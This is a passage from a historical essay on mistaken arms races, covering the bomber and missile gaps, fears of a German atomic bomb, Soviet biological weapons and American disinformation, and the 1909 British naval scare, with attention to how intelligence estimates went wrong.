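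The analysts admitted that they lacked enough intelligence to estimate the future bomber force "with a confidence that satisfies us", so they reasoned from Soviet needs. They assumed that Soviet leaders would want to be able to destroy American nuclear forces and that long-range missiles would not be ready in time, and concluded that the Soviet Union would put a substantial effort into bombers. Each step was plausible, but by the late 1950s the Soviet leaders had decided to concentrate on missiles instead. They built fewer than 100 Bisons and kept about 100 Bears in service.

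Worst-case estimating also affected how analysts treated the few aircraft they could count. In May 1957, officials reviewing new bomber figures noted that the figures came from observed deliveries and "should be considered as minimums", according to CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength*. This was logical because some bombers might have escaped notice, but if analysts treat every count as a minimum, uncertainty can only raise the total.

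Forecasts of Soviet bomber numbers fell quickly once better evidence arrived. John Eisenhower, who worked in the White House for his father, the president, compared two estimates in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The 1957 estimate forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960, and the 1958 estimate cut this to between 100 and 200.

### What the bomber gap cost

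In April 1956, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Stuart Symington, a Democrat and the first Secretary of the Air Force, began hearings on air power. It heard 100 witnesses in 63 sessions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Symington Subcommittee's Airpower Findings*. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, testified that the Soviet Union would be the stronger side from 1958 and might then feel it should attack. According to Krepon, the subcommittee concluded that the Soviet Union already had more B-52-class bombers than the United States.

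Requests for money followed. N.Z. Press Association's *Strategic U.S. Bombers* reported that in June LeMay asked for another $3.8 billion a year for several years, on top of the $5 billion his command was due to receive. Charles Wilson, the Defense Secretary, called a Democratic plan to add $1.16 billion to the Air Force budget "phony" and said the Bison was vastly inferior to the B-52, according to *Extra Money Held Unnecessary*. The Senate still voted nearly $1 billion more than the administration wanted, just under 3 per cent of the $34.9 billion defence budget.

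Wilson had shown some alarm himself. TIME's *Airplane Slowdown* reported that shortly before the hearings he had called for raising the B-52 production goal from 17 a month to 20. The next year he announced that American intelligence had overrated Soviet production and cut the goal to 15. He had other reasons for the cut, including an improved B-52 that was still being tested. Raising production from 17 a month to 20 would have cost $288 million a year at $8 million per aircraft, but TIME described the rate of 20 as theoretical.

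By then the administration had seen photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. In July 1956, U-2s photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons, although the Air Force had claimed there were almost 100. The White House used this evidence to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s. But it kept the flights secret, so it could not show Congress why the CIA had lowered its figures. Some members of Congress suspected that the White House had ordered the reduction to save money, or that the earlier figures had been inflated to win money for the Air Force.

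The bomber gap therefore changed at least one production goal and one Senate vote. Its wider effect on the American bomber fleet is harder to establish. *Are you really in a race?*, Belfield's essay on mistaken races, presents the growth of that fleet to more than 2,500 aircraft as a response to the inflated estimates. But the Air Force had introduced one of its main bombers, the medium-range B-47, in 1953, two years before the Moscow display. As early as January 1948, a presidential commission had demanded more bombers than President Truman wanted. Much of the build-up would probably have happened without the ten Bisons.

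### Sputnik and Khrushchev's boasts

The missile gap began with claims that were true. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced the successful test of an ICBM, and in October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Sputnik shocked the American public, but Ryan and Keeley point out in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that the government had expected a Soviet satellite by the end of the year. The launches proved that Soviet engineers could build a very powerful rocket, but gave no indication of how many such rockets the Soviet Union would deploy.

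The most influential warning came a month later in the *Gaither Report* (1957), known by the name of its panel's chairman. The government had ordered the study in April to examine civil defence, including fallout shelters, and more than ninety people eventually took part, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The report covered much more than shelters, and warned that by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might be able to attack an American bomber force that would be "almost completely vulnerable". The panel wanted the bombers ready to take off within 7 to 22 minutes and recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, more than half of it on civil defence.

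Official forecasts were also high. In December 1957 the intelligence agencies thought the Soviet ICBM programme might already be a crash effort. A year later they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by 1962, or possibly 1961. Senator John F. Kennedy warned the Senate on August 14, 1958 that the most critical years of the gap would probably be 1960 to 1964 (Kennedy, 1958).

Many experts sincerely believed the gaps were real. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at RAND, later recalled that he and a colleague did not join the institute's generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect. President Eisenhower was much less worried. He had better information about the bombers than his critics did, and he played down Sputnik in public, which made him less popular.

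On 5 February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. According to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a formerly secret CIA history, the agency's missile analysts responded to the claim by asking specialists in Soviet broadcasts to study Moscow's statements about rockets. In June the analysts accepted as fact that mass production had begun, even though they had little new evidence of deployment.

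The boast was an exaggeration, since Khrushchev's government knew how few missiles it had. He had reason to impress the West, because that winter he was demanding that the Western powers accept a German peace treaty on his terms within six months, and a large missile force would have strengthened his position. The agencies had already imagined a force of 500 missiles, so his claim of mass production confirmed their high forecasts but did not create them.

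### Counting factories instead of missiles

In August 1959 the CIA convened a panel of missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. The panel had expected the Soviet Union to carry out 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by that summer, but intelligence agencies had detected only 15. The panel concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, but thought the Soviet Union could still have as many as 400 to 500 missiles ready by late 1962.

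Later forecasts started from factory output. For the National Intelligence Estimate approved in February 1960, which gave the American agencies' common view along with any dissents, analysts matched the lower forecast to the output of one missile plant and the higher one to the output of two. They assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy large numbers of the SS-6, the missile it kept testing, and did not know that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few.

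The SS-6 was a good rocket but a poor weapon because it was enormous, needed extensive support facilities, and used super-cold fuel that could not stay in the missile for long. The Soviet Union preferred to wait for smaller missiles that were easier to operate. Continued testing was therefore consistent with either a large or a small deployment, and the analysts wrongly inferred a large one.

The table shows the main forecasts of launcher numbers, which matter more than missile numbers because a missile cannot be fired without a launcher. The last column gives the number American analysts worked out in the 1960s, when they had much better evidence.

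| Date | Forecast of February 1960 | Forecast of June 1961 | Estimate of September 1961 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | – | – | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 50–100 | 10–25 (in September) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 100–200 | – | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 150–300 | 75–125 | 91 |

The missile gap did not exist, although Soviet missile strength did grow. The February 1960 forecast of that strength was at least 35 times too high for the following year, but only four to five times too high for mid-1963, because the Soviet Union had by then begun to deploy newer missiles.

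The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributes a count of four to a 1961 estimate, which Belfield dates to June. The count comes from Ellsberg's memoir. But the agencies' joint figure in June was 50 to 100 launchers, and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the September estimate, gave 10 to 25. Ellsberg's number matches the later count, so he was right about how small the force was, but officials in 1961 were less certain than he remembered.

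### What the Soviet Union could do, and what it would do

The forecasts of early 1960 were lower than those of previous years, which caused an uproar. A former Defense Secretary had testified that the Soviet Union could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, because the agencies now considered what the Soviet Union intended to do as well as what it could do.

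Senators suspected a trick. At a hearing on 29 January, Lyndon Johnson said they would find out why the government had changed its "yardstick". Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, replied that the agency had gained more evidence about the Soviet programme and had not simply switched methods. He could not reveal that some of the evidence came from U-2 flights.

The senators' concern was reasonable. Weapons take years to build, so a government that plans only for an enemy's likely intentions can be unprepared if the enemy changes its mind. But an estimate of what a country could do has no obvious upper limit, because it depends on how much else the country is assumed to give up. Worst-case figures are useful for testing whether a defence would survive. They become misleading when politicians treat them as forecasts, as happened in the Senate.

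The older measure still had support in June 1961, when Roger Hilsman, the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, argued that the estimate should include the largest ICBM force the Soviet Union could have by the middle of that year, as well as the probable one. Giving both numbers would at least have let readers see how much of the threat came from the assumptions.

### Each service's estimate

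The armed services interpreted the same limited evidence very differently. The table gives their forecasts for mid-1963, when the actual number was 91.

| Date of estimate | Air Force | Main or CIA forecast | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 640 | 350–450 | Low end of main range |
| August 1960 | 700 | 400 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 550 | 150–300 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 250 | 75–125 | Same as main forecast |

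The Air Force operated the American bombers and ICBMs, so a high estimate of Soviet missiles strengthened its case for more of both. The Army and Navy competed with it for money and had less to gain from a high estimate. Parkinson and Potter count 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate and describe them as advancing the services' short-term interests.

The disagreement over bombers had followed the same pattern. In 1957 the Navy favoured the lowest figures and the Army thought the forecasts too high. The other agencies thought the totals included tankers, but the Air Force wanted to count every aircraft in them as a bomber. An honest difference of judgement could explain one such dispute, but it is a less convincing explanation when each service took the same side on both weapons.

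Self-interest does not explain all of the overestimates, though. The State Department, which did not buy missiles, sided with the Air Force on the early years of the February 1960 forecast. The Army and Navy also overestimated, expecting 50 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961 when they made their forecast in August 1960, according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Their figure was far closer than the CIA's 150 or the Air Force's 200, but still more than ten times the actual number. The CIA's historians also had an institutional reason to criticise the services.

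The Air Force explained the lack of visible missile sites by saying that the agencies were looking in the wrong places. It kept its own list of suspected sites, and a joint committee had to demand a copy before other analysts could check it. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 locations. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam and rated none of the others as probable and four as possible.

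CIA analysts were also puzzled by the absence of a workforce. Based on American missile construction, they calculated that a force of the predicted size might require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. U-2s had not photographed large parts of the Soviet Union and could have missed the sites, but it was much harder to believe that such a large effort had left so few other traces. The CIA still went on forecasting hundreds of missiles, because the continued tests suggested that deployment was coming.

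### How photographs closed the gap

A few well-chosen U-2 flights might have settled the question sooner, but Eisenhower limited flights because each one violated Soviet airspace and could provoke a crisis. Pressure over the missile gap helped persuade him to approve more. On 1 May 1960, a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected launch sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya. The United States then stopped flying U-2s over the Soviet Union and lost its best source of evidence on the missile gap.

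In August 1960 a satellite in a programme called Corona returned the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space. They were less sharp than U-2 photographs but covered a far larger area. A mission in December photographed an ICBM site for the first time, and by the summer of 1961 the pictures were good enough to identify missile complexes under construction.

Human sources helped analysts interpret what they saw. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, told his British and American contacts in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a great ICBM force when it hardly existed. Penkovsky might have been mistaken or planted by the Soviet government, but other evidence supported his account. In October 1960 a new type of missile had exploded at Tyuratam, killing or injuring hundreds of people, and analysts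 gradually worked out that the Soviet Union was developing a successor to the SS-6.

The June 1961 estimate reduced the forecasts but left open whether the missing sites were well hidden or did not exist. After satellites identified two ICBM complexes, the agencies issued a new estimate of 10 to 25 launchers on 21 September. They believed they now had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviet Union was most likely to put ICBMs. The Air Force still disagreed, putting the number at about 50.

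The September estimate also shows that the Soviet Union had between 250 and 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at targets in Europe. Khrushchev's boasts had hidden this force, though it gave Soviet claims of great missile power some basis. Analysts had overestimated another part of the missile force, but they had expected fewer medium-range missiles in the long run than Soviet planners evidently wanted.

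### The Gilpatric speech and Cuba

The new Kennedy administration changed its mind before the September estimate. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, told the broadcaster WGBH that by February or March 1961 he and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had concluded that the gap was in America's favour. McNamara said so to reporters at an informal meeting, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had warned of a Soviet lead for years.

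On 21 October, in a speech that Kennedy had approved, Gilpatric said that the United States had 600 heavy bombers, along with many other weapons, and could retaliate after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. TIME's *Our Real Strength* printed long excerpts. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), he explained that the speech was directed partly at the Soviet Union, because of the dispute over access to Berlin, and partly at America's NATO allies.

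Exposing a boast that has deceived a rival can also be dangerous. Khrushchev had withdrawn his latest deadline over Berlin four days before Gilpatric's speech. Ellsberg, who influenced the speech, later came to think that Soviet leaders took it as Kennedy's reply to the withdrawal and as a deliberate humiliation. Belfield, following Ellsberg's account, describes the enormous Soviet nuclear test of 30 October as an immediate response. The speech is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Khrushchev had publicly announced a 50-megaton test on 17 October, before the speech.

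The link to the Cuban missile crisis is more plausible. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began installing medium-range missiles in Cuba. It had hundreds of such missiles but only 38 ICBM launchers in the middle of that year, while the United States had about 170 ICBMs by the time of the crisis, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Ingredients of Effective Deterrence*. Missiles built to hit Europe could reach American cities from Cuba. While the bluff worked, Khrushchev could enjoy some of the influence of a large ICBM force without paying for one. After the Americans exposed it, moving existing missiles to Cuba was a quick way to regain some of that influence.

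The speech may have made Khrushchev feel a more urgent need to act, but the imbalance that the missiles in Cuba were meant to correct would have existed without it. He also had other motives, including defending Cuba against an American invasion.

### Why America still built a thousand Minutemen

After correcting its false estimates, the United States went on to deploy about a thousand Minuteman missiles, ICBMs that crews could keep ready to launch from underground silos. This suggests that the false estimates did not drive the American missile build-up. In the speech where he described American superiority, Gilpatric also announced that the administration had increased the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles.

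Momentum is one explanation for why the missile programme continued. Companies had hired workers and built factories, and the military had planned bases around the new missile. Cancelling it would have wasted money and left the country with older missiles that were harder to maintain. But momentum is a weaker explanation for why Kennedy's officials were expanding production, rather than just continuing it, months after they had privately concluded that the United States was ahead.

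Domestic politics better explains the expansion. Kennedy had spent years warning about a missile gap, and influential senators of his own party had supported the Air Force's complaints. A sudden cut would have looked like an admission that he had misled voters. It would also have exposed him to the charge Eisenhower had faced, of understating the threat to save money. The satellite photographs were secret, so the administration could not publish its best defence.

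Bargaining with the Air Force probably mattered too. In June 1961 the Air Force was still predicting 1,450 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1966, and a few hundred Minutemen would have seemed dangerously few by comparison. McNamara needed the Air Force's cooperation on other changes, and agreeing to a large force was one way to get it. On this account, the final number depended more on what each side could accept than on any calculation of what deterrence required.

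The United States also had respectable military reasons to build a substantial missile force, even without a missile gap. In September 1961 the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had few launchers but wanted several hundred, and could add 100 or perhaps 150 a year from about 1963. At the highest of these rates, it would have had about 575 by mid-1966. American planners also wanted enough missiles left after an attack to hit many kinds of target. It is much less clear that these reasons justified a thousand missiles.

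The false estimate was therefore not the only cause of the build-up. Belfield suggests that the missile gap brought the development and stockpiling of ICBMs forward by around five years, but the United States was already working on them. An American ICBM failed its first test flight in June 1957, two months before the successful Soviet test. The scare more likely affected the speed and size of the build-up than the decision to have one. By 1961 it had also left behind campaign promises, enlarged factories and an Air Force with strong allies in the Senate, none of which depended on continued belief in the gap.

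The timing of the corrected estimates made a large difference. Wilson learned that the Soviet bomber threat was exaggerated before American factories had reached the higher B-52 production goal, and he cut the goal below its level before the scare. McNamara learned the truth about Soviet missiles after more than three years of public alarm. By then, American officials could change what they told Khrushchev more easily than they could change their weapons orders.

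## Secrecy about the German atomic bomb and Soviet biological weapons

The missile gap began with successful tests and a boast, but a country can also start racing against a rival that has announced nothing. The rival may be silent because it is hiding a weapons programme or because it has none. How much an outsider should infer from that silence depends on how likely the rival would be to stay silent if it had no programme.

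Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that an enemy is building an atomic bomb. In wartime the enemy would probably say little about nuclear research either way. If the chance of silence is 95 per cent with a programme and 80 per cent without one, silence should raise the analyst's estimate only to 44 per cent. But suppose physicists who had published freely suddenly stop. If the chance of this is also 95 per cent with a programme but only 10 per cent without one, the estimate should rise to 86 per cent.

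In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. He was right, and Soviet spies had already reported the same thing. Allied scientists suspected the same of Germany, but they were mostly wrong.

### Why the Allies feared a German bomb

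Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written with the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. The German army began a uranium research programme that autumn, with the physicist Werner Heisenberg among its leaders. In 1940 Germany captured a Norwegian factory that produced heavy water, which is useful in some reactors.

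Refugee scientists in Britain and America had worked with the German physicists and knew how good they were. In 1940 two refugees in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb might need only about a pound of a rare form of uranium. They pointed out that the data behind their calculation were public, so Germans could have reached the same result. They saw no defence except to have a similar bomb and threaten to retaliate.

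The fear was therefore reasonable, and for a time partly correct. But as Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* points out, the United States did very little until 1941, when an Australian physicist brought over Britain's findings and pressed American scientists to act. Roosevelt approved a serious effort that October. It became the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its most expensive year.

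### The German decision of 1942

In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full bomb programme. Belfield gives three reasons. The physicists and Albert Speer, the armaments minister, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Heisenberg could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Small-scale research on a reactor continued.

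For nearly all of the Manhattan Project, the United States was racing against a programme that Germany had chosen not to build. Germany made that decision only eight months after Roosevelt's approval, and most of the project came afterwards, including the first chain reaction in December 1942 and the enormous factories for uranium and plutonium.

The Allies had some clues that Germany was not rushing to build a bomb. During the war Peierls looked through the lecture lists in a German physics journal and found most physicists teaching their usual subjects at their usual universities, which would have been odd during a crash programme. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany was doing no large-scale work on a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer proof, since a few missing physicists and one hidden factory might have been enough to make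 one.

Groves got better evidence from Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies through Europe. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientists found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading member of the German programme. The papers showed that Germany had not even achieved a chain reaction, which the Americans had managed two years earlier. In April 1945 the mission reached the Germans' last experimental reactor, in a cave at Haigerloch, and confirmed that it had never worked.

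### Rotblat's departure

By the end of 1944 the original reason for the Manhattan Project no longer applied, and one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left because of this. Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had come to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team. *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985) explains that he had persuaded himself that the Allies needed a bomb solely to stop Germany from using one.

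Well before he left, Rotblat thought Germany was unlikely to finish first, because the Americans were finding the work so slow and expensive even with their vast resources. But he stayed because he could not rule out a German shortcut, as he said in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, an account of his life. He was assuming the worst case, and no amount of American difficulty could have refuted it. He resigned only after hearing towards the end of 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project long before.

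According to The Independent, Rotblat had heard an American general say that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, which gave him another reason to be uneasy. He might have found it harder to leave if he had trusted the Allies with the weapon.

*Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of Rotblat, describes him as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once a German bomb was out of the question. A reader of Belfield's essay argued that the others at Los Alamos had the same information. Everyone there could see the project's slow progress, but it is less certain that they had the intelligence about Germany, which Rotblat heard from a British colleague.

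The authorities accused him of spying, nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons, according to Digital Commonwealth's record of an interview with him. Secrecy had already prevented the Allies from seeing how weak the German programme was, and inside Los Alamos it kept his objection from colleagues who might have agreed.

Rotblat later wrote that many others stayed because they were curious to see whether their calculations were right. Some hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Ending the war with Japan was a serious reason to finish the work, but nobody had used it to justify starting in 1939.

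### A mistaken race or sensible insurance

Belfield calls the Manhattan Project a mistaken race. Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union had no serious bomb programme during the war, and Britain had no serious independent one after the Americans took the lead. He argues that without the scientists' advocacy the United States, like the other powers, would have decided against a serious programme, and that its effort may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, international control might have had a better chance.

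The decade is a guess. Fission was public knowledge, and British scientists had already concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. It is also unclear who would have built one first after the war. If Stalin had, the delay could have made international control less likely.

One reply to the essay accused it of hindsight. The scientists of 1940 could not know what Germany would decide two years later, and a Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe. On this view, the project was reasonable insurance even though Germany never built a bomb.

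The disagreement narrows when the decision to start is treated separately from the decision to continue. Say that a German monopoly would do 100 units of harm, that an Allied bomb would prevent 80 of them, and that building one costs 10, including the harm of bringing nuclear weapons into the world sooner. If p is the probability that Germany would otherwise get a monopoly, building is worthwhile when

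80p > 10, or p > 12.5 per cent.

Someone who put p at 30 per cent in 1941 was right to start. By December 1944, p might have been 1 per cent. Much of the money had been spent by then, so a lower p could justify continuing. But even if stopping would have saved only 4 of the original 10 units, p would have had to be above 5 per cent for the German threat to justify it.

Belfield accepts that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante" to begin the project. His case is stronger for the later years. Accurate information would have been extremely valuable in 1942 or 1943, and the work continued even after it arrived in 1944. Another reader suggested that the tragedy was therefore continuing the project, not Einstein's letter. The insurance argument doesn't justify continuing, because it depends on a danger that had passed. Any defense of the project's last months has to rely on the war with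 Japan or the coming rivalry with the Soviet Union.

### A true announcement that Moscow doubted

The Allies wrongly suspected that Germany's silence about its atomic research concealed a large bomb programme. Soviet officials later refused to believe the United States when it publicly announced that it had ended its biological weapons programme.

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. The country destroyed its stocks and converted the laboratories. In April 1972 the American and Soviet governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development, production and possession of these weapons. They had removed on-site inspections from the British draft, so neither side could check whether the other was complying.

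According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Soviet leadership had already decided to cheat, and approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. The expanded programme used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses deadlier and harder to treat. It grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, and by 1990 it had tested 13 agents for use as weapons.

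A closed American laboratory could mean that the United States had honestly renounced biological weapons, or that it had secretly moved the work to another site. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how Soviet officials told their scientists that America was still doing offensive research, usually explaining that the work had moved to universities and private companies. When the Soviet health minister visited a former American weapons site in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial.

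American publications made the suspicion more plausible. In 1970 a US Army journal ran an article about "ethnic weapons", pathogens that might harm some races more than others. In the Soviet Union, an article like that would almost always have meant official approval. Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers probably read it the same way, though an American journal could publish speculation that no one in government intended to pursue.

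### Who gained from the disbelief

The people who made the decision may not have shared this suspicion. Zilinskas writes that senior intelligence officials would have seen enough raw reporting to know that the American programme had ended. They may not have passed this on. Soviet military intelligence had often exaggerated American strength to the General Staff, which used the figures to win money for weapons.

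Two men, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov, had much to gain from a larger programme. Ovchinnikov wanted to rebuild Soviet genetics, which had been damaged by decades of official pseudoscience. He reportedly said that party leaders would not pay for ten new medicines, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but former weapons scientists largely agree that he was the most influential advocate. Smirnov ran the existing programme and had to defend it against officers who thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary.

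Nixon's renunciation helped those sceptics, because the United States had given up biological weapons partly for their lack of military usefulness. A story about secret American research would have answered them well, and Zilinskas infers that Smirnov used it. His inference fits what each man wanted, but the Russian government still keeps the relevant documents closed.

The expansion would also have made sense if Soviet leaders had believed Nixon. In slides presented at the University of Maryland (2013), Leitenberg lists the end of the American programme as an opportunity for the Soviet Union to gain a unilateral advantage. An enemy that had stopped working on these weapons might be less prepared to defend against them. So the expansion is poor evidence of what Soviet leaders believed about the United States.

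The Soviet biological weapons programme began in 1928, when no other country is known for certain to have had one. Some expansion in the 1970s was likely whatever the Americans did, because Ovchinnikov was influential and the generals wanted new technology. The supposed American threat may have affected how large the expansion was.

### American disinformation

Part of the American government was secretly telling Moscow the opposite of what Nixon had announced. From 1959 Joseph Cassidy, an Army sergeant, pretended to sell secrets to Soviet intelligence while working for the FBI. He passed on a mix of real and false data about nerve gas to try to sidetrack Soviet chemical weapons research, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Cassidy's Run*, David Wise's book on the operation.

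From 1965 the FBI and the Army also tried to mislead Soviet scientists about American biological research. Leitenberg told Congress that after November 1969 they used a double agent to send messages claiming that the United States still had a covert offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

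The historian Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, said at a conference that the Cassidy operation may have spurred the Soviet Union to produce more lethal agents, according to a newsletter account reproduced in Ramsay's *Cold War Stories*. In the subtitle of *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Garthoff asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

The false messages ended only months before the Soviet leadership approved the expansion, so they could have contributed to it. In their 2012 history of the programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that a false belief about America "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet anthrax work, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises the book more cautiously, saying that the deception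 perhaps reinforced a belief Soviet officials already held.

Two years later Leitenberg told Congress, based on interviews with Soviet officials and senior scientists, that the disinformation had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The disinformation could still have had some effect on anthrax production, which was a narrower matter. In the University of Maryland slides, he also noted that no informant had heard of the deception and that none of the available Politburo documents mentioned it.

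Neither point is decisive. The Central Committee documents he obtained date from 1986 to 1992, at least 14 years after the decision, and a report from a prized spy would have reached very few people. Even managers in the civilian half of the programme were not cleared to know how leaders had reached their decisions. But Zilinskas, who co-wrote the 2012 book, later listed six factors behind the decision and did not include the American deception. The evidence shows that the United States sent false messages at a dangerous time, but not that those messages changed a Soviet budget.

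There is much better evidence that accurate American information helped the Soviet programme. The Soviet military's small biological bomb closely resembled an American design that the Defense Department had carelessly published. Leitenberg adds that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one visible in the American programme before 1969.

The Soviet Union also ran deceptions. In the early 1970s the General Staff thought the United States was well ahead, which, according to Zilinskas, led to efforts to make Soviet forces look more advanced. American officials became very worried about a supposed Soviet lead in chemical weapons. A Soviet general later said that the Soviets had considered these weapons secondary but matched every American system anyway because they could not concede superiority. If he was right, each side made chemical weapons look more important to the other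 than its own planners considered them.

### Rivals that were stronger than they looked

Belfield's cases do not show how often governments overestimate their rivals, because he chose them for being mistaken races. He acknowledged this choice after a reader objected that his essay discussed two overestimates at length and mentioned counterexamples only in passing. He said he meant the essay as a warning, not a claim about frequency.

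Governments have also underestimated their rivals' weapons programs. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Some Americans had expected this to take a decade after the war, and the CIA had judged mid-1953 the most probable date. The agency repeated that date in a memorandum three weeks after the test, before its analysts knew that the bomb had exploded. The analysts had underestimated Soviet industry and did not know how much Soviet spies had learned from the Manhattan Project.

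Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq declared and found nothing seriously wrong. American analysts thought an Iraqi bomb unlikely before the late 1990s. After the war, inspectors discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, partly by an electromagnetic method that the Manhattan Project had used and most experts considered obsolete. Iraq might have had a bomb several years earlier than the analysts expected.

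Western agencies missed most of the Soviet biological weapons programme at a time when Soviet scientists were hearing about an American one that didn't exist. The agencies learned the scale of the Soviet programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet weapons institute, defected to Britain in October 1989.

| Programme | What the other side believed | What existed |
|---|---|---|
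| German bomb, 1942–44 | Possibly a serious programme | Small-scale research |
| American biological weapons after 1969 | A secret offensive programme, in Soviet briefings | No offensive programme |
| Soviet biological weapons, 1970s and 1980s | A much smaller programme | The largest in history |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Most likely in mid-1953 | Tested in August 1949 |
| Iraqi bomb, 1990 | Unlikely before the late 1990s | A large hidden programme, possibly a few years from success |

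These five cases cannot show which error is more common, because historians write about dramatic mistakes far more often than about accurate estimates. Belfield gives reasons to expect overestimates, including fear and the fact that arms makers and armed services benefit when a threat looks larger. Those pressures were strong during the missile gap. But they affect how people interpret evidence, so they do little to prevent underestimates when a rival successfully hides a programme.

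Underestimates can also intensify a race. The Soviet atomic test in 1949 came earlier than the US government had expected, which made it more alarming. In January 1950, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, against the advice of Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leading scientists. If the government had expected the test in 1949, it might still have built the hydrogen bomb, but with more time to consider an agreement first.

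A surprise can also distort later estimates. Ramsay quotes a press report on a 1989 internal CIA review, which found that every major assessment from 1974 to 1986 had substantially overestimated Soviet plans to modernise and expand strategic nuclear forces. One reason was that analysts had projected from the rapid Soviet build-up of the late 1960s, whose pace the Soviet Union never approached again.

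American analysts also misjudged Iraq. They had missed a real nuclear programme there before 1991, so they were reluctant to treat a lack of evidence as reassuring, and in 2002 they wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. Saddam Hussein had added to the confusion by leaving some doubt about his weapons, partly to deter Iran.

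## Advocates at home: the 1909 naval scare and Japan's Fifth Generation computers

The Soviet advocates of biological weapons and the American armed services that forecast Soviet missile numbers were intermediaries, describing a rival's technology to the officials deciding how to respond to it. An intermediary can make a rival look stronger even when the rival claims nothing or has only announced a goal.

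In 1909, British admirals and politicians warned that Germany was building warships faster than before, which the German government denied. In 1981, a Japanese ministry described the computers it hoped to have in ten years, and Western scientists and officials used the plan to argue for programmes of their own.

### Battleships ordered early

Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, making all earlier battleships obsolete, including its own. Sondhaus explains in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that this wiped out Britain's advantage and gave Germany a chance to catch up. German law set a published timetable for building ships, and a new law in 1908 raised the rate to four large ships a year. Britain's programme for that year had only two.

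The timetable implied that Germany would have 13 dreadnoughts, including the faster battle cruisers, by the spring of 1912. In July 1908 rumours spread in Berlin that Germany was starting some ships early. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* reconstructs what the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, learned next. Philip Dumas, the departing British naval attaché, later wrote that he had told his superiors the Germans were doing this to keep shipyard workers employed during a slump. His successor, Herbert Heath, reported in October that Germany had placed contracts for two battleships at least six months early, before its parliament had voted the money.

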